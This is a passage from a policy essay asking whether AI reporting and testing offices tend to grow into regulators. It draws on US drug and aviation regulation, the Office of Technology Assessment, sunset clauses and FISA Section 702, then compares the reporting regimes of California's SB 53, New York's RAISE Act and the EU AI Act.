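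American drug regulation is the best example of light rules becoming strict ones. In 1902, the Department of Agriculture announced a Drug Laboratory, which began with one chemist. Meadows (2006) calls it an important step towards organising federal drug research and, eventually, regulation, in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, a history in the Food and Drug Administration's own magazine. The first federal drug law followed in 1906.

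The laboratory and the law probably had a common cause, so the order of events doesn't show that the laboratory was a foothold. The campaign for the law had begun in the 1870s, and a history published by the FDA says that it was "originally a trade movement".

The 1906 Act banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs. Companies did not have to send the government anything before selling a product, and officials had to prove in court that a label was false, which they often failed to do. After the government seized a worthless cancer treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law in 1912, but officials then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. A former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes won his case even though the government produced the death certificates of people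 who had taken it.

By 1933, the agency was recommending a new law to replace the 1906 Act, and it sent an exhibition of dangerous and useless products around the country, which a reporter named the Chamber of Horrors, according to the FDA's chronology *Time Line*. An agency campaigning for wider powers is what Niskanen's model and Ball's story would lead one to expect. But the campaign was not enough to pass the bill. It was stuck in Congress until 1937, when a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people, many of them children. The 1938 Act required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not respond to an application in time, the drug was approved automatically.

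The next disaster happened mainly in Western Europe, where thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, caused thousands of birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. In October 1962, Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. It also required the FDA to approve each drug explicitly before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the FDA took no action.

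The 1962 law supports the objection more than the 1938 law does. Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey had blocked it under the existing rules, yet Congress responded by requiring proof that drugs were effective. Senator Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence behind many medicines. The scandal let reformers pass rules they had already prepared, including some that the scandal had not shown to be necessary.

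Few people would call the 1938 safety requirement unwarranted. The later requirement to prove effectiveness removed many useless medicines, but it also hurt smaller companies, as Peltzman described. Meadows reports long-standing complaints that reviews were too slow, which Congress addressed in 1992 by charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers. An objector could reasonably accept the safety requirement and consider part of the effectiveness requirement unwarranted.

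The case is also an imperfect precedent for a reporting office. The officials who enforced the 1906 Act could prosecute from the start, and 56 years passed between the Act's labeling rules and the requirement to prove that drugs were effective, far longer than the ten to twenty years Ball predicted.

### An agency that protected airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board had strong powers from the beginning. A 1938 law let it decide which airlines could fly between which American cities and what they could charge. Borenstein and Rose (2014) say in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* that the industry itself won this protective system. Existing airlines kept their routes, and a newcomer had to persuade the Board that the public needed another carrier.

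Bailey, who later sat on the Civil Aeronautics Board, writes in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that the Board did not admit a single new major national airline between 1938 and 1976. Even established companies struggled to expand. Continental Airlines sued after waiting eight years for permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, according to Navasarkian's *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (2022). In 1975, the Board refused to let Federal Express use five larger aircraft, so the company kept flying small jets wing-tip to wing-tip on its busiest routes.

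Passengers paid more on routes the Board controlled than on airlines that flew only within California, which were outside its control. In 1974, a 338-mile flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost $18.75, while a 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67, almost twice as much per mile. Bailey cites a later estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than they would have been under the Board's formula, saving consumers about $28 billion that year.

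That figure gives some idea of how large R can be when a regulator protects incumbents. If the institution in the earlier no-danger example risked one year of protection on this scale, the break-even value of h would fall from 0.2% to about 0.07% ($20 million / $28 billion).

But Congress gave the Board control of routes and fares from the start, because the airlines and many policymakers wanted that, so the Board did not grow out of something harmless. Its economic rules hardly changed for forty years, and it lost a function in 1966, when accident investigation moved to the new National Transportation Safety Board, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The history shows how harmful capture can be, but not whether an information office is likely to be captured.

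People inside the Board helped end it. In 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings, organised by the law professor Stephen Breyer, that compared fares route by route and showed that neither weather nor traffic explained the difference. The economist Alfred Kahn became the Board's chairman in 1977. He and colleagues including Bailey allowed discounts and opened routes before Congress acted, so that legislators could see that competition worked. Congress deregulated air cargo that year and passenger flights in 1978. The 1978 law ended the Board's powers in stages. In 1980, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reminded legislators that the Board itself would cease to exist on 1 January 1985 unless they intervened, and they did not intervene.

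Niskanen's model fits this case badly, because Kahn and his colleagues worked to abolish the bureau they ran. A president who wants a smaller agency can appoint people who agree. The bureau's remaining functions went elsewhere, with subsidies for small towns passing to the Department of Transportation and antitrust powers to the Department of Justice. Safety regulation stayed with the Federal Aviation Administration.

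### An adviser that Congress stopped paying

The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest of the five to an AI office that only collects and analyses information. Congress created it in 1972 to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. Executive agencies had to supply the information it requested, and its board of legislators could issue subpoenas, but the office could not regulate anyone or run a laboratory. Its reports described options without recommending one.

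The Office grew, as Niskanen would have predicted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts its funding at $2 million in 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995, almost a fourfold increase after inflation. Congress capped the staff at 143 from 1985, and the Office reported 143 employees every year until 1991. It also used many contractors, and the reported number rose to 193 and then 210 when the method of counting apparently changed to include them, so a cap on staff may not stop an agency from growing through contractors.

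The Office also took on more subjects. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended its funding, complained that it had "increased its mission to other areas beyond science". Carpenter and Lewis (2004) say in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that many Republicans resented its move into fields such as health care. This was mission creep, but in 23 years it never led to the Office gaining power to restrict anything, and it gave opponents a reason to close the Office.

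Critics said that the US Office of Technology Assessment's reports came too late and duplicated the work of other agencies. Conservatives accused the Office of bias, particularly over a study that cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defence plan. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they removed its funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the Office, so it could revive the Office by funding it again. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left this out.

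Demand for the work continued after the institution closed, and GAO has since taken it up. GAO carried out a trial assessment in 2002 with a budget of up to $500,000. In 2019, it opened an office for science and technology with 49 analysts and a plan to grow to 140, almost as many as the closed institution's staff cap.

An advisory body with no powers can still influence restrictions, because legislators read its reports. The Congressional Research Service says the Office's assessments helped shape laws on energy, the environment and health. Nobody seems to have measured how much the assessments improved those laws, or whether a slanted report ever helped pass a bad one.

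### Leverage, disaster and constituency

Three conditions might explain why some of these arrangements hardened and others did not:

| Case | Leverage without a new law | Disaster | Organised support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | Strong over agencies and contractors | Large data breaches | Two successive administrations | Binding on agencies, voluntary for most companies |
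| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | Little | None that moved Congress | Weak; both industry and consumer groups attacked the draft | No federal law |
| Drug regulation | Prosecution for false labels | Poisonings in 1937, thalidomide by 1962 | Reformers in Congress and the agency itself | Review of safety, then proof of effectiveness |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Full control of routes and fares | None | Major airlines and their unions | Abolished |
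| Office of Technology Assessment | None | None | Narrow, mostly within Congress | Lost its funding |

The leverage explanation fits the two cases Liu chose, but drug rules became binding without procurement. Leverage seems to determine who a rule can reach before Congress acts. In cybersecurity, it reached bodies the government paid. In AI, the government is a large customer, and its export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026, can reach even a company that sells it nothing. By this measure, voluntary AI review is closer to the Cybersecurity Framework than to the privacy principles, and its reach may be wider.

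A disaster alone was not enough either. Data breaches led only to voluntary guidance in 2013. The 1933 drug bill had an agency behind it but no disaster, and it stalled. Congress changed the law when it had both an outrage with identifiable victims and a proposal ready to pass. If that pattern holds for AI, an office adds to the risk of restriction mainly by having a draft ready when a crisis comes. This pattern doesn't show how good the law would be without such a draft.

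The usual explanation for why agencies survive is that an organised constituency supports them. Shockley (2012), in *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies*, compares the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Office of Technology Assessment and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress closed, with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived. He attributes the difference to the Endowment's lively network of supporting organisations. But the major airlines and their unions supported the Board, and Bailey counts them among the powerful opponents of reform. The explanation can be tested only if a network's strength is measured separately from whether its agency survived.

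### Why five cases give no base rate

Two of these five arrangements hardened, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often such arrangements do. People remember the FDA because it became powerful and the Civil Aeronautics Board because its abolition was unusual, while advisory offices that did dull work and stayed small are largely forgotten. The five also started from different positions. Only the Office of Technology Assessment was an institution confined to providing information, and the privacy principles were not an institution.

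Even if five information offices were chosen at random and none had led to unwarranted restriction, the true rate of such failures could still be high. If that rate were p, the probability of finding no failures would be (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 45%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, the break-even value in the example without danger, would require about 1,500 offices with no failures, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 5%. It would also require a comparison group of similar governments without such offices. Historical cases can make a large foothold effect more or less plausible, but they cannot confirm a "no-regret" claim that requires a rate below 0.2%.

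Political scientists have more systematic evidence about whether agencies survive. Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in 1976 and found that only 27 of the 421 American agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that this method favours survivors, because it misses any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

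Lewis instead followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had gone by the end of the period. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure that The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* used. An agency's risk of termination was about two-thirds higher under a president from a different party than the president under whom it was created. Carpenter and Lewis later found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work, whereas theorists had assumed that it simply falls with age. Their explanation is that closing an agency is difficult, so politicians wait to learn how a new one behaves before they do it. High deficits and divided government make termination less likely.

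These results are evidence against an AI office being permanent, but weaker evidence than the 59% figure makes them seem. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it had lost its name, location and original functions, even when much of its staff and work continued elsewhere. He notes that functions usually survive. For instance, Congress replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission with the Surface Transportation Board, which took over its remaining duties. His data also exclude purely advisory bodies, although they include the Office of Technology Assessment.

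More importantly, the foothold objection is about whether agencies gain powers, not whether they survive. An agency could last a century without restricting anyone, or obtain licensing powers in its third year and lose them in its sixth. Neither study records whether agencies gained powers, and Lewis says that an agency whose mission had changed beyond recognition could still appear in his data as the same one. The most useful study would follow the legal powers of offices created only to collect information or run tests over several decades.

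Lewis found that agencies Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. If, for illustration, an office created by executive action had a 4% chance of closing each year and a statutory one had a 2% chance, the first would have a 44% chance of surviving twenty years and the second a 67% chance. The statutory basis that Winter and Bullock want for the US testing centre would therefore help its expertise last, but it would also give any foothold effect more time to operate.

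## Do sunset clauses end institutions that are no longer needed?

Opponents of the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Office of Technology Assessment needed majorities in Congress to get rid of them. Under a sunset clause, a body closes on a set date unless the legislature acts, so its supporters need a majority to keep it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, but that the difference matters a great deal because legislation is so hard to pass.

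In Washington, abolishing a body and renewing one both normally take the House, the Senate and the President. Suppose each has an even chance of supporting the body, independently of the others. Without a sunset clause, the body survives unless all three oppose it, so its chance of survival is seven in eight. With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three support it, and its chance falls to one in eight. The true difference is smaller, because politicians bargain and members of a party vote together.

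The idea of a sunset clause predates the term. The US Constitution limits funding for the army to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force legislators to reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen finds this argument plausible but not obviously right. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, and they may examine it less carefully when they renew it.

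Hamilton's example also shows that an office that depends on regular funding already has a kind of expiry date. A reporting duty has none, because leaving it in force costs the government almost nothing, so a sunset clause makes more difference to a reporting duty than to an office that Congress has to fund every year.

### What an expiry date can remove

A legislature can put an end date on a body, a power or a reporting duty, and ending one does not necessarily end the others. Closing an evaluation body saves its budget and disperses the staff who might have pressed for a larger role, but companies may still have to send their reports to another department. If only a power expires, such as the power to demand a company's test results, the staff remain and can ask for it back. If only a reporting duty expires, companies stop filing reports, but the government keeps the old ones. If the body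 has already helped bring about a licensing law, that law stays in force unless it has its own expiry date.

In the no-regret arithmetic, closing a body early lowers h, the added risk of restriction, but also gives fewer years of benefit. The figures below use the earlier example without danger, with its net benefit of $20 million spread evenly over twenty years and the cost of an unwarranted restriction still at $10 billion. The yearly risks are illustrative.

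| Added risk of restriction | Closed after 7 years | Closed after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% every year | $7 million − $14 million = −$7 million | $20 million − $40 million = −$20 million |
| 0.001% in the first year, 0.002% in the second, and so on | $7 million − $2.8 million = +$4.2 million | $20 million − $21 million = −$1 million |

If the risk is the same every year, early closure reduces the loss but can't turn it into a gain. If the risk grows as the body ages, early closure can let the body pass a no-regret test it would otherwise fail. In Dean Ball's account, the risk grows over ten to twenty years as AI threatens more professions, so a sunset clause is a good answer to his version of the objection. But this assumes that the body actually closes, and the legislature could keep renewing it for twenty years.

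### What happened in the states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in April 1976. It scheduled 39 boards, which oversaw workers ranging from barbers to hearing-aid dealers, to close over six years unless legislators continued them, according to *Sunset Laws*. By 1982, 36 states had some version of the practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. The states closed 271 boards and agencies between 1976 and 1982, but the total had reached only 325 by January 1989.

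South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and the Mercatus Center counted five states that had repealed theirs by 2014. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early pace did not last because the first reviews cleared out a backlog of useless boards and the surviving agencies then learned how to get through a review.

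The same summary reports a study by Jones and Quandt of about 60 years of state data, in which adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise of about 27% in output per person within ten years. That seems too large an effect to come from reviewing bodies such as barbers' boards. The average effect became much smaller when Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states had negative results. Their finding that gains taper off after about five years fits the closure figures better.

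Texas has had a sunset system since 1977 and runs it more thoroughly than most. A Texas agency typically faces abolition every 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Beforehand, the commission's staff study whether the state still needs the agency, invite public comment on their findings and recommend changes. They have to ask whether the agency does anything the law does not authorise, and whether it could protect the public with lighter rules. Both questions would be useful in reviewing an AI office suspected of mission creep.

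The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews, which led to 42 agencies and programmes being abolished outright and another 54 being abolished with their work transferred or consolidated. About 7% of reviews therefore ended an agency or programme completely. This low figure could mean either that most agencies were useful or that they were good at defending themselves. An agency's work can also continue after it is abolished. In 2025, legislators let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by declining to pass a bill to continue it, and moved the lottery and charity bingo to the state's licensing department.

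The reviews have done more to remove rules than to remove agencies. In two recent legislative sessions, Texas dropped 68 kinds of licence, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 people and businesses in fields such as guard-dog training. This is the most encouraging result in the state record for someone worried about unwarranted restriction. But it came from a permanent staff with time to study each agency, which an expiry date alone does not provide.

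### Three federal laws that lapsed

At the federal level, Congress attaches expiry dates to individual laws. The independent counsel statute, which Gersen lists among prominent examples of temporary legislation, ended the way reformers hope such laws will. Congress passed it in 1978, after Watergate, so that prosecutors outside the Justice Department's ordinary control could investigate senior officials, and it had to be renewed every five years. Republicans turned against it during the long Iran-Contra investigation, and Congress let it lapse in 1992 but revived it in 1994. Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton then turned many Democrats against it too, and in June 1999 it expired for good without Congress having to vote for a repeal.

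Even so, investigations already under way could continue, and the one into former housing secretary Henry Cisneros lasted until 2006. The Justice Department also wrote rules for appointing its own "special counsels", so a weaker version of the function survived. The independent counsel was also easier to end than an office that tests AI models would be, because politicians of both parties had personal reasons to fear it. Few of them would have such reasons to fear the testing office.

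Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a much longer record of renewal. Congress enacted it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' messages with those targets. The original law had an expiry date, and Congress set a new one at each renewal.

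Supporters of sunset clauses can point to the 2024 renewal of FISA Section 702, which turned the FBI's own rules for approving searches of Americans' data into legal requirements. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, by the FBI's own count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the count was already down to 5,518 in 2024, and the rules existed before Congress wrote them into law, so the renewal accounts for only part of the drop.

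The surveillance power lapsed in June 2026 for the first time in 18 years, more because of a dispute over an appointment than because of any finding that the country no longer needed it. After two short extensions in the spring, a procedural vote failed in the Senate in early June when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, and the power expired the next day (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Talks had collapsed over President Trump's choice of a housing official for a senior intelligence post (Washington Examiner, *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*, 2026).

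The surveillance continued because existing court authorisations, and the orders to companies that depend on them, remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* had criticised talk of the programme "going dark" as a way to press legislators into renewing it without reforms. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to replace the expiring authority. Anyone relying on a sunset clause to restrain an AI agency should expect officials to look for substitutes too, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic.

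By 18 November, Congress had still not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The lapse has given him bargaining power he would not have had under a permanent law.

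The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to an AI reporting scheme. It lets companies voluntarily share signs of cyberattacks with the government and each other, and protects those that do from lawsuits. It also addresses the foothold objection directly by forbidding federal and state agencies from using the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action against it. Agencies may still use the information to help shape rules aimed specifically at cyber threats to information systems.

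Banks, utilities and other industries affected by the Act want it extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026), and the White House has also called for a longer-term solution. Yet the Act lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since. A stopgap budget bill keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a longer renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech.

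A lapse of this Act also removes a safeguard. Information companies shared before the expiry date keeps its protection, including the limit on regulatory use, but a company that shares something during a lapse can't be sure of the same protection. A sunset clause for an AI reporting duty could avoid this problem by ending the duty and the power to collect reports, but permanently keeping the limits on how officials may use the reports.

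### An AI programme with seven years to live

The clearest AI proposal with an expiry date is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would create a Department of Energy programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

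Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over what the department requested, which could include their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. An official could delay a release by asking for more material, though this is not licensing in the usual sense because a model wouldn't have to pass the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) described the bill as a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation.

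The bill's text gives that prediction some support. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan under the heading "Plan for Permanent Framework", then update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. These recommendations are supposed to be based on the test results, but read literally, the bill would require the Secretary to recommend some licensing requirements even if the tests found nothing alarming. The plan would also suggest any new office, agency or extra funding that a permanent system might need. Separately, the programme would prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

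Congress would therefore have a draft of the permanent system about six years before the temporary one expired. The history of drug regulation suggests that a ready draft matters most when a disaster comes, and Congress could act on this one at any time. A licensing law passed in the third year would remain in force after the testing programme expired in the seventh. The sunset clause limits how long the testing programme lasts, but it does almost nothing to prevent the passage of a permanent licensing law, which is what holders of the foothold objection fear.

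The clause could also cover more. The bill does not repeal the developers' duties, though they would probably have no effect once the programme ended, since they all refer to it. It also does not require the department to destroy the model weights and data it has collected, or provide for an outside review before the expiry date. The regular reports to Congress would come from the department, which runs the programme and might want to keep it.

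A less noticeable provision protects better against mission creep. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Like a sunset clause, this requires whoever wants to extend the programme to find the votes. It is the opposite of the flexible definitions that Winter and Bullock recommend, and it has the drawback they describe, since a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations may soon cover the wrong models.

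### Routine renewals and badly timed ones

Critics of sunset clauses doubt that deadlines make legislators deliberate. *Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that temporary laws damage the political process and lack the benefits their supporters claim, such as better information and more flexibility for lawmakers. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Supporters of both Section 702 and the cybersecurity law tried to renew them through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. More than 25 civil society groups objected that adding Section 702 at the last stage would avoid a proper debate and vote. Renewing a law inside a huge bill on another subject allows little of the deliberation that Hamilton hoped for.

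Regular deadlines also reward lobbying. Gersen notes that temporary laws affect both how interest groups seek favours from legislators and how legislators extract favours from interest groups. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that business groups campaigned again for the cybersecurity law in November. These groups seem to want a useful law, but an AI evaluation body that needed the support of the largest developers every seven years would have a strong reason not to offend them. A sunset clause could therefore lower the risk of restriction but raise the risk of regulatory capture.

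A sunset clause can also give people an opportunity to expand an institution. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used the Texas reviews to increase the size and scope of government, because legislators have to pass a bill to keep an agency alive and others can add their proposals to it. It recommends ending that "must pass" status. The Congressional Research Service's list of options for Congress on Section 702 includes widening the definition of the companies that must help with surveillance. If an AI reporting office came up for renewal, people who wanted licensing would know years in advance when to propose their amendments.

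Expiry dates still have some use. Some institutions have closed under them, and an approaching deadline gave reformers influence over Section 702. But the federal lapses of 2025 and 2026 had more to do with a shutdown, a disputed appointment and an unrelated demand about speech than with whether anyone needed the law. Sunset clauses will therefore end some institutions, but they won't reliably end the ones that are no longer needed.

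Supporters of capacity building worry that a programme could lapse just before the danger arrives. Winter and Bullock plan for a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. If Congress had passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill at the end of 2026, the programme would expire at the end of 2033, well inside that period. Skilled testers might start leaving a year or two earlier, since few people want a job that may soon disappear. Rebuilding the team could then take years.

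In the earlier example with a 1% chance of danger, capacity had an expected value of $1 billion. If the danger is equally likely to come at any time, and lapses leave the government without capacity for 5% of the period, the expected loss is $50 million. That is more than twice the $20 million that the institution was worth in a world without danger. This loss matters to anyone who thinks the danger might come, but it doesn't affect the strict no-regret test, because a person who is certain that the danger will never come can ignore it.

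### A date or a test?

A legislature could instead tie expiry to evidence. For example, an evaluation body might close after three years without finding a serious risk that developers had missed, or a reporting duty might end if AI progress stalled. Bengio and colleagues similarly proposed safety requirements that would relax automatically if progress slowed. Such a rule has the right aim, which is to end an institution when the reason for it has gone.

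It is hard to decide when that has happened. If the body judges its own usefulness, its staff have a reason to describe minor flaws as serious risks, as Ball predicts. Developers have the opposite incentive, since keeping quiet about what the body had found could help to close it. Years without serious findings may mean that the models are harmless, that the tests are poor, or that developers fixed their models because they expected a test. Officials and companies could argue for years over whether the condition had been met, a dispute that a fixed end date would avoid.

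Gersen's case for temporary laws suggests keeping the expiry date but using the time before it to gather information. He thinks such laws suit newly recognised risks because legislators who act in a hurry, with poor information, get a second chance once they know more. For an AI body, someone outside it would need to gather that information. The Texas commission is a workable model. A small review staff could report a year before expiry on what the body had found, which duties had spread beyond its mandate and what companies had spent on compliance. Legislators would then have this evidence when the expiry date forced them to vote.

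A period for winding down would reduce the harm from accidental lapses. A Texas agency may continue its business for up to a year after abolition, and Section 702 surveillance can continue for about nine months after the law's expiry. If an AI evaluation body's testing agreements had the same protection, a government shutdown would not interrupt them. But a wind-down period would also weaken the threat of expiry, because legislators feel less urgency when nothing stops immediately. Nearly six months after Section 702 lapsed, Congress had neither restored it nor agreed on a replacement.

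## Can a narrow mandate stop a reporting or testing body from regulating?

A narrow mandate confines an AI body to tasks such as receiving reports or testing models, whereas a sunset clause limits how long the body exists. Legislators can write a narrow mandate in several ways, and each blocks a different means by which the body could come to restrict AI.

### Five ways to confine an AI body

A legislature can set in the statute how large a model or company must be for a duty to apply. Officials then can't lower the threshold in small steps to reach more companies, as California's proposed Frontier Model Division could have done for fine-tuned models. But the duty will still reach more companies as computing gets cheaper, and officials may ask more of the companies it already covers.

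A body with no power to make rules cannot create duties that the legislature never voted for. It can still publish its interpretation of the law, though, and a company that wants to avoid a dispute may treat that interpretation as binding.

A limit on how officials may use reports blocks the step in Dean Ball's story where bored staff reread the certificates and find grounds for a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has such a limit. This kind of limit is hard to enforce, because an investigator who learns from a report where to look can often get the same facts with a subpoena. It also doesn't stop legislators from reading the reports and passing a stricter law.

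If one office receives reports and another punishes companies, the staff who read the reports have less motive to find fault, because they can't sue anyone. This protection depends on the rules for passing reports between the two offices, and the enforcement office may also have its own ambitions.

An express ban on licensing rules out the most feared outcome, but only for those it covers. The ban in Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 applied to only one section of that order. Even a ban that forbade every agency to require permission before a release would not prevent de facto licensing.

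### Pilots report to NASA

The best-known example of separation comes from American aviation. On 1 December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, but only that airline's pilots received a warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which studies aviation but doesn't regulate it, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, send the pilot a dated receipt, and add anonymous accounts to a public database.

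The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46 sets out what a pilot gets in return. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

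A separate FAA regulation forbids the agency to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

NASA's reporting system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. It has expanded to cover mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators, but in fifty years it has gained no power to regulate them. This is the best evidence that a body can collect sensitive information on a large scale, and even widen its work, without starting to restrict the people who report to it.

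A copy of NASA's reporting office may work less well in AI, for two reasons. First, aviation already had a powerful regulator, so nobody who wanted stricter rules needed to turn NASA's office into one. An AI reporting office may be the only specialised body a government has, which would make it the obvious place to put new powers. Second, the FAA has a practical reason to keep its promise to limit how it uses reports. It wrote that limit itself and could try to repeal it, but pilots would then stop reporting their mistakes. AI companies with a legal duty to report couldn't respond that way, so a government that broke a similar promise to them would lose less information.

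### Three AI laws

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have imposed reporting duties on frontier developers, but they give the power to punish violations to different bodies. The table draws on the statutes and on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models |
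|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Trained with at least 10^25 operations, or designated individually |
| Company size | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code |
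| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties | Attorney General, through the courts | Attorney General, through the courts | The European Commission, which includes the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

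### California: an emergency office and a prosecutor

SB 53 now separates reporting, rulemaking and enforcement more than an earlier draft did. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025, that draft would have had the Attorney General receive the incident reports and let him change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, and so decide which companies had to report. He would also have been the official who took companies to court.

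The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), splits up these jobs. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews the reports and, from 2027, publishes an anonymised summary each year. It can't fine anyone, and the only regulations it can make on incident reporting are ones that accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Governor of California (2025) presented this yearly review as the way to keep the law up to date.

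These limits would block much of Ball's story, because no official can lower the thresholds and the staff who read the reports can't sue. But information can still pass between the offices, since both the emergency office and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They have to consider trade secrets and security first, but the act has no equivalent of the FAA's rule against using reports in enforcement.

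The act also requires more than disclosure. A large developer has to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The developer decides what to promise, but because the state can punish it for breaking a promise, cautious lawyers have a reason to promise less. Frontier developers below the $500 million threshold also have to report incidents, although the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

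Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence base for future regulation. A supporter of capacity building will find this sensible, but an opponent can fairly reply that a limit on the first stage is weak evidence that the second will be limited too.

### New York: lighter duties and a new office

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes, most of which made the law less strict. The June version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Brookings notes, and the agreement cut these to $1 million and $3 million. CSIS reports that compulsory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections were also removed from the text.

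But the same agreement added an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers and report each year. Unlike California's emergency office, it has general power to make rules under the act, and the companies it oversees fund it through assessments. The lower fines favored the law's opponents, but someone worried about footholds might still prefer the original act, because it didn't create an office that could propose new duties or ask for more staff.

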